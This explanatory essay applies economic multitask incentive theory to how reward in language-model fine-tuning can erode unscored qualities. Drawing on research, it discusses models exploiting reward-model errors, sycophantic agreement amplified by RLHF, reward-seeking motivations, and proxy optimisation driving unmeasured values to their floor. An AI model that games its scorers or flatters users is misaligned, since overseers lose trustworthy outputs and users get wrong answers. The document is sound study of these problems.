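# Does multitask incentive theory apply to AI systems that bear no cost of effort?

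## What does multitask incentive theory say, and how is an AI model rewarded?

Multitask incentive theory is a branch of contract economics that studies jobs with several tasks, some easy to measure and some hard. Its central prediction is that workers paid only for the measurable tasks will neglect the others. This happens because time and attention spent on one task raise the worker's cost of further effort on another, so a bonus for the first draws effort away from the second. Economists call this shift *effort substitution*.

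Developers of AI systems appear to face the same problem. They score a language model's outputs and adjust the model to make high-scoring outputs more probable. The score measures part of what they want, such as whether a program passes its tests, but misses other parts, such as whether a colleague could later read and change it. Models trained this way can do well on the scored part and badly on the rest, much as an economist would expect. But the economist's explanation depends on effort being costly to the worker, who gets tired or would rather be at home, and a language model in training has no such costs.

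In both settings, the *principal* is the party that wants work done, and the *agent* is the worker or AI system that does it. The *performance measure* is the signal that pay or training reward depends on, such as a test score or the number of software tests passed. An *unrewarded quality* is something the principal values but the measure does not capture.

### The puzzle of the fixed wage

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, set out to explain why employment contracts so often pay a fixed wage, even where the employer has good, objective measures of output and workers respond strongly to bonuses. Earlier theory had no satisfying answer. It treated pay as a compromise between two aims: a bonus makes people work harder, but it also exposes them to luck, because measures of performance are noisy, and people who dislike risk want compensation for bearing it.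 For a job with a single task, Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, his Nobel lecture, gives the best bonus rate as

α = 1 / (1 + r σ² c″)

Here α is the share of each extra unit of measured output that the worker keeps, r is the worker's aversion to risk, σ² is the noise in the measure, and c″ is how fast the marginal cost of effort rises. If r σ² c″ equals 1, the worker should keep half of each extra unit. If the measure is perfect, σ² is zero and the worker should keep all of it. The share stays above zero for any finite amount of noise or risk aversion, yet Holmström observes in the same lecture that most employees are on fixed pay.

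The formula leaves out the second task. Holmstrom and Milgrom's main example is a dispute, current when they wrote, over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters treated teaching as a single activity and expected teachers to work harder if they were paid for results. Opponents replied that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking, and spoken and written expression in favor of the narrow basic skills that standardized tests cover, and that a fixed wage would do less harm. The 1991 model gives conditions under which the opponents are right. Similarly, if a factory pays by the piece, and volume is easy to count while quality is hard to judge, workers may turn out more pieces of worse quality. If inspection keeps the quality up, the machines may be damaged instead, because piece rates give workers little reason to look after them.

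Test-based pay can also lead teachers to cheat. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 gave her geography students answers to the statewide tests to improve her own rating. She raised the score without teaching anything, rather than by narrowing what she taught. Holmström's lecture describes a larger case in Atlanta, where investigators found cheating on a 2009 test at 44 of 56 schools. Even so, he treats teaching to the test, which the multitask argument was built to explain, as a larger part of the debate about teachers' pay than cheating.

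### The parts of the model

The agent chooses an amount of effort for each task, and t = (t₁, t₂, …) is the list of those amounts. Effort has a private cost to the agent, C(t), and brings the principal a benefit, B(t). The principal does not observe t, an assumption with the name *hidden action*. What the principal observes is a set of signals x, each of which depends on effort and also contains random noise, and the contract pays a wage that is linear in the signals:

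w = αx + base pay

With several signals, α is a list of rates, one for each. The agent picks t so as to make expected pay minus C(t), and minus an allowance for risk, as large as possible. The principal knows this and sets α accordingly. Base pay only settles how the two parties divide the gains, so the best contract is the one that leaves them the most to divide, which with a single signal is

B(t) − C(t) − ½ r α² σ²

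The last term is the cost of the risk that the bonus puts on the agent. The signals need not include B, and in the interesting cases they don't. For example, a school can observe test scores but not the whole value of an education.

For their main results, Holmstrom and Milgrom simplify further by treating effort as a single quantity, like hours, which the agent can divide among tasks at will. The cost of effort then depends only on the total, C(t₁ + t₂). They also drop the usual assumption that all work is unpleasant. The agent is content to work up to some total, t̄, and additional hours are costly only beyond that point. An agent on a fixed wage therefore works t̄ hours and does not mind how the principal wants them divided.

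### Proposition 1: the home contractor

A homeowner hires a contractor to remodel a house. Some of what the homeowner values, such as courtesy, attention to detail and helpful advice, is impossible to measure, while finishing on time is measurable. The contractor devotes attention t₁ to the unmeasurable qualities and t₂ to finishing on time. The benefit B(t₁, t₂) rises with both, but B(0, t₂) = 0, so a job done with no attention to the unmeasurable qualities is worth nothing even if it finishes on time. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's Proposition 1, the best linear contract for this job contains no bonus, even if the contractor is indifferent to risk.

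The proof compares three cases.

- With no bonus, the contractor works t̄ hours and splits them as the homeowner asks. The benefit is positive and the contractor bears no risk.
- With a positive bonus for punctuality, moving an hour from care to speed leaves total hours, and so the contractor's cost, exactly as before, while pay goes up. The same is true of the next hour and of every one after it. The contractor ends with t₁ = 0, the job is worth nothing, and only costs remain.
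- With a negative bonus (in effect a fine for finishing on time), the contractor gives up on speed altogether. The homeowner could have asked for that division under a fixed wage, so the fine gains nothing.

In an example with invented numbers, even a tiny bonus for punctuality reduces the homeowner's benefit to zero. Let the contractor's cost be ½(T − 8)², where T is total hours in a day, so that eight hours is the comfortable amount, and let the benefit be 20√(t₁t₂). On a fixed wage, the contractor works four hours on each side of the job, which gives a benefit of 80 at no cost. Now add a bonus of 2 for each hour spent on punctuality. The contractor spends every hour there and works until one more would cost 2, which happens at ten hours. The contractor is working longer, but the benefit is zero because t₁ is zero. With a bonus of 0.02, the contractor works only 8.02 hours, but t₁ and the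 benefit are still zero.

The conclusion that the bonus should be zero depends largely on two assumptions, that hours are perfectly interchangeable between the tasks and that the unmeasured task is indispensable. Holmström's lecture also covers the more ordinary case, where work on one task raises the marginal cost of the other but the two are not perfect substitutes. The bonus on the measured task should then be weaker, but not necessarily zero. The zero-bonus result does not depend on noise. It holds for a contractor who does not care about risk, and it would hold even if the homeowner could measure punctuality perfectly, because the problem is that the measure covers too little of the job.

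Holmstrom and Milgrom use the theory to explain why contracts rarely reward timely completion in home remodeling, where delays are frequent and can badly disrupt a household, but commonly do in commercial construction. Their explanation is that commercial building is more standardized, so buyers can specify and monitor quality, which makes it safe to offer a bonus for speed. They concede that the difference could also arise because homeowners keep changing the design, which would nullify any deadline. Their evidence from sales work is firmer. Erin Anderson and David Schmittlein studied electronic components firms and found that the best predictor of a firm using its own sales employees rather than independent representatives was the perceived difficulty of measuring what each salesperson sold. This suggests that measurement shapes how firms employ people, but it is only indirect evidence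 for the mechanism, because the researchers did not observe bonuses drawing effort away from unmeasured tasks.

### How developers train a language model

A language model is a program with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Given some text, it assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and it writes by drawing one token after another. In *pretraining*, developers adjust the parameters so that the model better predicts the next token across an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. The resulting model is good at continuing text but poor at answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook, gives an example using the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The pretrained version of Llama 3.1 405B continued with George W. Bush's name, followed by fragments of unrelated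 web text. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, wrote two sentences about Bush and stopped.

The first part of that further training is still imitation. Developers show the model questions with good answers, and it learns to predict the answers by the same next-token method. Scores come in with *reinforcement fine-tuning*, which repeats one short cycle a great many times:

1. The training program gives the model a prompt.
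2. The model produces several outputs, which differ because it draws tokens at random.
3. A scorer assigns each output a number.
4. An algorithm adjusts the parameters so that the better outputs become more probable and the worse ones less so.

"Better" usually means better than the others in the same batch. In a widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the program subtracts the group's average score from each output's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) describes a small experiment with groups of four and a score of 1 for success and 0 for failure. If one output succeeds, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the success receives about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If two succeed, the values are +1 and −1. If all four succeed or all four fail,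 every value is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. For this reason, Lambert reports, many developers keep only the problems that the starting model solves between 20 and 80 percent of the time.

The score is given to the output as a whole. *ReCo* (2026) states that in GRPO, the verifier grades the completed response, and the resulting value then multiplies the adjustment for every token in it.

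Some scores come indirectly from human judgement. Annotators choose which of two responses to the same prompt they prefer, and developers then train a *reward model*, typically a language model with a modified final layer, to give the preferred response a higher score. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) presents the standard formula, in which the probability that people prefer response A to response B is σ(R(A) − R(B)). Here R is the reward model's score, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability (unrelated to the noise σ² above). Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, and a lead of 2 gives about 88 percent. Once trained, the reward model can score outputs that no person has read. Lambert reports that InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI system whose method later systems followed, used 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the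 reinforcement stage that came next.

The other source of reward is an automatic check. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) lists unit tests, answer verifiers and theorem provers among the checkers that can replace a reward model. The language model Mellum 2 was trained with such checks in its reinforcement stage. According to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), every prompt in the data has an unambiguous test of correctness, so the developers need no reward model "whose noise could dominate the gradient signal". If the check covers only the final result, the method is *outcome-graded training*.

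The Mellum 2 argument is about noise, which the 1991 model calls σ². It is a good argument, but Proposition 1 has nothing to do with noise. A calendar reliably shows whether a contractor finished on time, but not whether the work was done well. Automatic checks can be just as narrow. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, an output earns a reward of 1 if it reads as a connected chain of steps and reaches the right end point, even if the steps in between break the rules of the task's grammar. If the principal cares about those steps, their validity is a quality that goes unrewarded.

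### The KL penalty

A model that training pushes hard towards a high score may reach it in ways nobody wanted. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, gives the usual reason for caution: if training maximizes a reward model's score and nothing else, the language model may exploit the reward model's errors. Developers therefore often add a charge for moving away from the starting point. They keep a frozen copy of the model as it was before reinforcement fine-tuning, the *reference model*, and train for

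average score − β × KL(trained model ‖ reference model)

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, and β sets how heavily that difference is penalized. The program estimates the penalty token by token, as β times the difference between the logarithms of the two models' probabilities. If the reference model gave a token a 10 percent chance and the trained model gives it 40 percent, the difference is the logarithm of four, about 1.39. With β at 0.1, the value in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), the penalty for drawing that token is about 0.14. The penalty is negative when the model draws a token that has become less probable, but averaged over everything the model might write, it is never negative.

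Lambert reports that many developers of reasoning models (models that write out long working before they answer) removed the penalty because their training runs had grown longer and their rewards had become harder to exploit. However, *ReCo* still describes the penalty as a frequent addition to GRPO.

### Where is the cost of effort?

Much of the economic model has a counterpart in this procedure. The developer is the principal, the score corresponds to the signal x, and the strength of the training push roughly corresponds to the bonus rate. The cost of effort, C(t), has no obvious counterpart. The basic training objective contains a score and perhaps a KL penalty, but no term for effort. The KL penalty is a cost of moving away from the reference model, so a careful answer incurs no more of it than a careless one if the reference model was equally likely to write either.

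Lambert derives the exact probabilities that would maximize the penalized objective. Each output's probability under the reference model is multiplied by e^(score/β), and the results are rescaled to total one. If a tidy program and a messy one both pass the tests, they have the same score, so the objective doesn't favor the messy one. Both probabilities are multiplied by the same factor, and the ratio between them stays the same as before training.

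The contractor neglects advice because time spent giving it slows the work. A language model in training has no time to save, does not tire, and has nothing else it would rather do, so it is unclear why it would neglect anything.

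## Does the theory depend on effort being unpleasant?

The theory does not depend on effort being unpleasant. The contractor in Proposition 1 is content to work eight hours a day, and a bonus for punctuality still makes him drop the unmeasured half of the job. Holmström warns in his lecture against taking the word "effort" literally and assumes only that the work is costly to the agent beyond some base level.

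Single-task models usually assume that nobody works without a bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom explain in a footnote that this assumption is a convenience, because the amount of work an agent would do without a bonus doesn't affect the best contract when there is only one task. That amount can matter a great deal when there are several tasks. In their example, teachers teach some higher-order thinking without a bonus for it, and a bonus for test scores can lead them to stop.

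### The cross-effect

The neglect comes from how work on one task changes the marginal cost of another, meaning the cost of doing a little more of it. Holmstrom and Milgrom write this effect as C₁₂. The tasks are substitutes if work on one raises the marginal cost of the other (C₁₂ > 0) and complements if it lowers that cost (C₁₂ < 0).

The agent does each task up to the point where its marginal cost equals its bonus. From this, Holmstrom and Milgrom derive how effort responds when a bonus changes. With two tasks, a small increase in the bonus on task 1 changes effort on task 2 at the rate

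−C₁₂ / (C₁₁C₂₂ − C₁₂²)

C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how fast each task's marginal cost rises as the agent does more of that task. The denominator is positive for the cost functions they consider, so the response has the opposite sign to C₁₂. Whether the agent likes the work does not enter the formula, which depends on how marginal cost changes and not on whether that cost is high, low or negative.

An invented cost function makes this concrete:

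C(t₁, t₂) = ½(t₁² + t₂²) + c·t₁t₂ − (1 + c)(t₁ + t₂)

Here c is the cross-effect, a number between −1 and 1. For any such c, cost is lowest at one unit of each task, where it equals −(1 + c). This is less than the zero cost of doing nothing, so this agent would rather work than sit idle. Now suppose the principal pays a bonus of 0.75 per unit on task 1 and nothing on task 2.

| Cross-effect c | Efforts without the bonus | Efforts with the bonus | What happens to task 2 |
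|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (1, 1) | (2, 0.5) | The bonus crowds it out |
| 0 | (1, 1) | (1.75, 1) | Nothing |
| −0.5 | (1, 1) | (2, 1.5) | The bonus helps it |

When c is 0.5, the agent first raises task 1 to 1.75, where its marginal cost reaches 0.75. This raises the marginal cost of task 2 from zero to 0.375. Because task 2 earns no bonus, the agent cuts it to 0.625. That cut lowers the marginal cost of task 1, so the agent does more of it, and the process settles at (2, 0.5). The total cost there is −1.125, so the agent would prefer the job to idleness even without pay, yet it has halved its work on task 2.

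The crowding out gets worse as c rises. With this bonus, the agent abandons task 2 once c reaches about 0.69. At c = 1, cost depends only on total effort, as in Proposition 1, and any positive bonus makes the agent abandon task 2.

The cross-effect also determines how large the bonus should be. Holmstrom and Milgrom work this out for a teacher whose students sit a test of basic skills, while nothing measures higher-order thinking. If the test is free of noise and the teacher does some of both, the best bonus on basic skills is

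α₁ = B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂/C₂₂

B₁ and B₂ are what the principal gains from a little more work on each task. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of task 2 that the agent drops for each unit added to task 1, so the formula subtracts the value of the work that the bonus displaces. In the invented example, C₂₂ is 1. If both tasks are worth 1 at the margin, the best bonus is 0.5 when c is 0.5, and 1 when c is zero. When c is −0.5, the best bonus is 1.5, which is more than task 1 is worth, because the bonus also brings in unpaid work on task 2. If the test is noisy and the teacher is risk-averse, the best bonus is closer to zero in all three cases.

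Opponents of paying teachers by test scores are therefore right if drilling basic skills leaves teachers less energy for discussion. But if students who read fluently are easier to teach to think, a bonus for reading scores could improve both reading and thinking.

### An agent with no costs

Holmstrom and Milgrom do not consider an agent whose work costs nothing, because they assume that cost rises ever more steeply as the agent does more. But the rest of their model still gives an answer when the cost is zero. The cases below are derived from the model and are not published results.

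Suppose first that the agent can do up to four units of each task, however much it does of the other, and that only task 1 earns a bonus. The agent does four units of task 1. Task 2 earns nothing, but the agent doesn't mind the effort and doing it takes nothing away from task 1, so the agent is indifferent about it. The principal can simply ask for four units of task 2 as well, so measuring only task 1 does no harm here.

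Now suppose that the tasks share a fixed total of eight units. Any positive bonus on task 1 leads the agent to spend all eight units there, because each unit spent on task 2 would forgo the bonus. If the job is worthless without task 2, as in Proposition 1, the principal's benefit falls to zero. The contractor at least worked longer hours in return for his bonus, whereas this agent works eight units with or without one.

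The forgone bonus is an opportunity cost, because the agent loses it by doing task 2, even though nothing about task 2 is unpleasant. A limit can also have the opposite effect. If the agent can do no more of task 1 than it has done of task 2, a bonus on task 1 also leads it to do more of task 2, as a negative c did in the example with costs.

The first case is reassuring only if an indifferent agent will do as the principal prefers, which Holmstrom and Milgrom assume about workers on a fixed wage. The bonus gives the agent no reason either to neglect task 2 or to do it.

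Some recent work on AI still includes a cost of effort. In *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), a framework for long-running personal AI agents, the agent chooses a hidden effort level e between 0 and 1 at a cost of ½cₑe². *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that systems in which one AI agent delegates to others closely match the structure of principal-agent problems in economics, which it illustrates with a standard model of shirking. A worker can work hard at a cost of 10 or shirk at no cost, and the employer sees only whether the outcome is good or bad. The worker shirks on a fixed wage. To prevent this, the employer must pay at least 100 for a good outcome.

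That model has only one task, and without the effort cost of 10, the worker has no reason to shirk and the employer has no problem to solve. Anyone who applies the shirking model to an AI system therefore has to explain what the cost of effort stands for. The multitask argument doesn't need a cost of effort if something else makes the tasks compete.

### Limits in place of costs

Theorists had already replaced the cost of effort with a limit on effort in models of people. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) give the agent a fixed budget of effort and no cost for using it. They add in a footnote that this makes little difference, because for any fixed cost per unit of effort, some budget would lead an agent without costs to behave identically. The models still differ when the stakes change, since a stronger reward can make an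 agent with costs work more, while an agent that has already used its whole budget can only shift effort between tasks.

Their main example is a student whose grade depends on a test and on homework. Studying improves both scores, cheating improves only the test score, and looking up answers online improves only the homework score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an hour of studying adds 2 points to each score, while an hour of either shortcut adds 3 points to one. If the grade depends only on the test, the student cheats, because an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the grade and an hour of studying adds 2. If the two scores count equally, the student studies, because an hour of studying adds 2 points to the grade and an hour of either shortcut adds 1.5. The student has the same number of hours in both cases, and the teacher never observes studying directly. The limit on hours makes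 it possible for studying to be neglected, but whether that happens also depends on how the grade weights the scores the teacher can observe.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove a general version of this. The evaluator can induce a given pattern of effort unless the agent could improve the observable scores by moving effort from that pattern into other actions. If some rule that rewards higher scores can induce the pattern, a weighted sum of the scores can too.

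Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan (2026), in *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems*, adapt this model to language models. They describe an output by a list of non-negative numbers, one for each characteristic, including unwanted characteristics such as invented facts. The language model produces whichever feasible output scores highest on the reward implied by its prompt. An output is feasible if it stays within a budget, which represents the computation the model may use at run time, and satisfies constraints on its proportions, which represent the limits of the model's abilities.

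For example, suppose a model asked for a reading list cannot avoid inventing at least one reference for every ten real ones. If the list is limited to eleven references and the reward counts only real ones, the highest-scoring list the model can produce has ten real references and one invented one. Maximizing the reward produces an invented reference that earns no credit, because the model cannot supply the ten real ones without it. Raising the limit to 22 doubles both numbers.

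Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan compare these constraints to the substitutes and complements of Holmstrom and Milgrom. Their paper is mainly about when combining the outputs of several copies of a model gets around such limits, but it also shows that one can write down a multitask problem for a language model without any cost of effort. The theory takes the constraints as inputs, so someone would still have to measure which ones real models face.

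### When the limit lies in the world

The shared limit can be on the world's resources rather than on the agent. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021), resources are limited, but the AI agent has unlimited energy and no preferences beyond its performance measure. It can still leave the principal worse off than if it had done nothing.

In their model, the principal cares about L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but the performance measure covers only some of them. The agent changes the world step by step from an initial state and eventually raises the measure as high as possible. A constraint determines which states are possible. It is strictly increasing in every attribute, so more of any attribute uses up some of what is available for the rest. Each attribute also has a floor below which it cannot fall.

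Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The value of a state is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100, a limit that represents users' finite attention and limited screen space. The measure includes only advertising revenue and engagement quality.

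For example, suppose that revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each. The squares add up to 100, the system's limit, and the total value is 16. As the system shifts resources toward revenue and engagement, the total rises to a peak of 20, when all four attributes equal 5. Until then, the designer would have good reason to think the system was working well. But the measure keeps rising after the peak, so the system continues until revenue and engagement are about 7.1 each and the other two are zero. By then the measured part has risen from 2 to 14.1, and the total has fallen to 14.1, below where it started.

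Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the measure is at its floor. If a missing attribute were above its floor, the agent could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise a measured attribute, so the state would not be final. This is the reasoning of Proposition 1, with the world's resources in place of the contractor's hours.

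Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that an attribute can reach its floor without disaster, and their second theorem gives the condition under which disaster follows. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. If this holds, then for any measure that leaves something out and any level of value, however low, optimization eventually brings the principal to that level or below, provided that a missing attribute has a low enough floor. This is true whatever algorithm the agent uses. Conversely, if the condition fails, there is some incomplete measure that an agent can push to its maximum while the principal's value keeps returning to an acceptable level.

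The damage can be much worse than in the recommendation example. There, the squares in the constraint grow again once an attribute falls below zero, so the system gains nothing by pushing it further. Suppose instead that two attributes, s₁ and s₂, have a sum that cannot exceed zero, and that the principal's value is −e^(−s₁) − e^(−s₂), which falls increasingly fast as either attribute shrinks. When both are zero, the value is −2. A system rewarded only for s₁ pushes s₂ to its lowest possible value. If that is −3, the principal's value is about −20, and if it is −10, the principal's value is about −22,000.

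Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer several remedies, each of which needs its own assumptions. The simplest is to make the agent hold every unmeasured attribute at its starting level, so that any gain on a suitably chosen measure is a gain for the principal. In the recommendation example, however, the total stays at 16, because with diversity and well-being fixed at 7, revenue and engagement are already as high as the limit allows. One of the reviews that the machine-learning conference NeurIPS published with *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) also objected that in a world that changes by itself, holding things constant is interference. If the measure omits the height of a growing tree, for example, the agent has to keep cutting the tree back.

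The principal can also revise the measure as the world changes. At each step, the measure should include the attributes with the highest *sensitivity*, meaning the value the principal gets from an attribute per unit of the shared limit it uses. In the example, revenue and engagement start with a sensitivity of 0.5, against about 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so the designer was right to begin with them. When all four attributes reach 5, the sensitivities are equal, and the designer should stop the system there, at the peak of 20. This remedy requires an agent that changes the world slowly enough for people to react and that lowers unmeasured attributes only when it gains by doing so. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that without the second requirement, the safest course is to switch the agent off at once, because it might destroy a great deal for a negligible gain in the measure.

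Their last remedy combines the two. The measure contains the most and the least sensitive attributes, the agent holds everything else fixed, and the principal keeps updating which attributes the measure contains. In theory, this leads to the best possible state. But the same NeurIPS reviewer objected that nobody can compute sensitivities without knowing the principal's true values, and that a designer who knew those values could put them directly into the measure. This is a strong objection to using the remedies in practice, but it doesn't affect the theorems about neglect.

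Another NeurIPS reviewer wrote that the assumptions of strict increase "are doing a lot of work". This criticism matters more for language models. The theorems assume that every attribute draws on the same limited resources, so they can't be used to explain why two qualities compete. The assumption is reasonable for a recommendation system because screen space is limited, and an item included for variety takes the place of one that more people would click. It is less obvious for a computer program, which can both pass its tests and be easy to read. If making the program readable uses no resources needed to pass the tests, an agent gains nothing by making it less readable, and the first step in the proof of the first theorem fails.

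Neglect may not even require competition for a shared resource. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, write that it remains unclear whether the scenarios Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe are easy to avoid. In their own model, the agent chooses the course of action with the highest expected score, at no cost and with no explicit shared resource. They consider settings where the vast majority of possible outcomes are worth almost nothing to the principal. If the score carries too little information about what the principal values, a capable agent is likely to end up at one of these worthless outcomes. The agent aims for a high-scoring state of the world, and few such states happen to have the unrewarded quality, so the quality is lost without being traded for anything else. Under their conditions, random or simple behavior is safe, and limiting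 the agent's capability by the right amount produces outcomes of real value.

The two ways of modeling a costless agent differ in what happens when the agent is indifferent. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the principal decides what the agent does. Marklund and colleagues break ties with a fixed ordering of the possible outcomes that doesn't depend on what the principal wants. An AI developer cannot assume either rule, because what a model does about an unscored quality depends on how training changed the model. Where the economic mechanism is supposed to apply, the developer also has to identify the limited resource that makes an AI system's tasks compete, like a contractor's hours or the space on a screen.

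## How can a reward change qualities that it does not measure?

Training can change an unscored quality even if that quality doesn't compete with the scored one for a limited resource. Reinforcement fine-tuning selects among outputs for the same request, and it can only make whole outputs more or less probable. When it makes a program that passes its tests more probable, it also makes that program's way of handling errors more probable, whether careful or careless. If passing programs tend to handle errors less carefully than failing ones, training for passes makes careful error handling rarer. Similarly, a coach who picks basketball players by height ends up with a team that has large feet, because taller people tend to have larger feet.

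This kind of selection does not require an agent that compares the rewards for two tasks. The contractor in the economic model does compare them, so it matters whether a trained model resembles the contractor.

### Is reward a payment?

The contractor wants money as much after the job as before it. The bonus affects his work because he knows about it and acts to get it. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the score arrives after the output is complete, and the algorithm uses it to adjust the model's parameters. This adjustment doesn't require the model to know about the score or want it.

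Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reward is a rule for changing an agent and suggests the name "cognition-updater". In his example, a person trains an AI by pressing a button whenever the AI puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the computations that led the AI to do so. The AI might later work out that the button changes it, but that gives it no reason to press the button, because training strengthened its pursuit of trash rather than button presses.

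Turner argues that training need not produce agents that want reward, even though it selects for high reward, because it selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. He adds that evolution selected for reproductive success without producing creatures that aim at it above all.

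Turner accepts that an agent could come to pursue reward if it already had reward in mind when it acted well, because training would then strengthen those thoughts. He had not analyzed training that begins from a pretrained language model, which matters because such a model has already read a great deal about rewards and tests. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, treats the pursuit of reward as one of several motivations that would all produce high-scoring behavior in training. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* calls the pursuit of reward a natural hypothesis, since the goal is simple and requires no unnecessary reasoning about means and ends. The score alone cannot show which motivation a model has, and *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* warns that nearly identical behavior in training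 can lead to very different outcomes in deployment.

The difference between the two views matters most for multitask theory when the scoring changes. A model that pursues the score could change its behavior as soon as it learns of a new scoring rule, as the contractor does when he hears of a new bonus. A model that was shaped by past rewards but doesn't pursue the score would keep its habits until further training changed them. Selection during training has the same effect on either view, and that effect can be calculated.

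### The optimum under a KL penalty

Let q(y) be the probability that the reference model writes output y, p(y) the probability after training, and r(y) the score. The penalized objective is then:

Σ p(y) r(y) − β Σ p(y) log[p(y)/q(y)]

The probabilities that maximize it, which Lambert also gives, are:

p\*(y) = q(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Here Z is the sum of q(y) e^(r(y)/β) over all outputs. To see why this is the best choice, take logarithms and rearrange, which gives r(y) = β log[p\*(y)/q(y)] + β log Z. Putting this into the objective turns it into

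β log Z − β KL(p ‖ p\*)

The first term doesn't depend on p. The second is zero if p equals p\* and negative otherwise, so p\* is the unique optimum. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives this proof. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak et al., 2022) interprets the result as an update of beliefs, in which the reference model provides the starting beliefs and the scores are the evidence.

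The reference model's habits therefore carry over, sometimes even when the reward opposes them. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that answers with a left-leaning response 90 percent of the time and a neutral one 10 percent of the time. A user values the first at 1 and the second at 2. If those values serve as the scores and β is 1, neutral answers rise only to 23 percent. Scores of 0 and 3 would raise them to 69 percent. Wang and colleagues prove that if scores must lie between zero and some maximum, the scheme that serves the user best gives the maximum to every response above a threshold and zero to every response below it. The best reward therefore deliberately exaggerates what the user wants, because of the effect this has on the model's probabilities.

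### The covariance rule

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the same optimum to work out what happens to a quality that the score ignores. Call the quality g, with g = 1 for a careful output and g = 0 for a careless one. Its average changes by exactly

Cov(g, e^(r/β)) / Z

where Cov is the covariance across the reference model's outputs, which is positive if the two quantities tend to be high together. If 1/β is small, e^(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β and Z is close to 1, so the change is approximately Cov(g, r)/β. As 1/β rises from zero, an unrewarded quality therefore starts to change at a rate equal to its covariance with the reward.

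Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model writes four kinds of program. A program scores 1 if it passes the tests and 0 if it fails. If e^(1/β) is 4, training multiplies the weight of each passing program by four.

| Program | Before training | Weight after multiplying | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes, careful | 30% | 1.2 | 43% |
| Passes, careless | 30% | 1.2 | 43% |
| Fails, careful | 30% | 0.3 | 11% |
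| Fails, careless | 10% | 0.1 | 4% |

Training raises the share of programs that pass from 60 to 86 percent and lowers the share that are careful from 60 to 54 percent. The reward does not penalize care, and half of the passing programs are still careful. Care becomes less common overall because three quarters of the failing programs were careful, and training makes failing programs rarer. No amount of this training can lower the share of careful programs below 50 percent, which is their share among passing programs.

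The covariance here is 0.3 − 0.6 × 0.6 = −0.06. If the shares of careful and careless programs among the failures were swapped, the covariance would be positive. The share of careful programs overall would then start at 40 percent and rise to 46, but it could not exceed 50 percent.

This effect has a close counterpart in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. Their cost function can be defined here as the smallest KL penalty that allows given shares of passing and careful programs. Near the reference model, with β equal to 1, its second derivatives C₁₁ and C₂₂ are about 4.44, and the cross-effect C₁₂ is about 1.11. Their formula for how one task responds to a bonus on another gives −0.06, which equals the covariance between passing and care in the reference model. Passing and care behave as substitutes because they are negatively correlated in what the reference model writes, not because either takes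 effort.

The contractor's attention to unmeasured work falls to zero, however, while care in the programming example stops at 50 percent. The difference arises because every hour the contractor moves to punctuality earns him a little more, whereas a careless program that passes scores no higher than a careful one. Care can vanish only if no careful output gets the highest score, and even then the pressure toward high scores may have to be very strong. If careful programs score 0.99 and careless ones 1, for example, 1/β would have to be about 460 to reduce the ratio of careful to careless programs to a hundredth of its starting value. A bonus of 0.02 was enough to eliminate the contractor's attention to unmeasured work.

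Shapira and colleagues point out that strong training can also reverse the direction of the change, because e^(r/β) gives the highest scores more and more weight as 1/β grows. Suppose half of a model's outputs are careful and all score 0.5, while nine tenths of the careless ones score 0 and the rest score 3. Careful outputs have the higher average, so their share rises very slightly at first. But it falls to 36 percent at 1/β = 1 and to 6 percent at 1/β = 2, because the rare careless outputs that score 3 get so much weight.

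Shapira and colleagues looked for such correlations in reward models by studying *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with a user's belief even when it is wrong. For each prompt in which a user suggested a wrong answer, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. They then drew N responses from a model and kept the one with the highest score. As N grew, agreement became more common on the prompts where it had scored higher and less common on the others.

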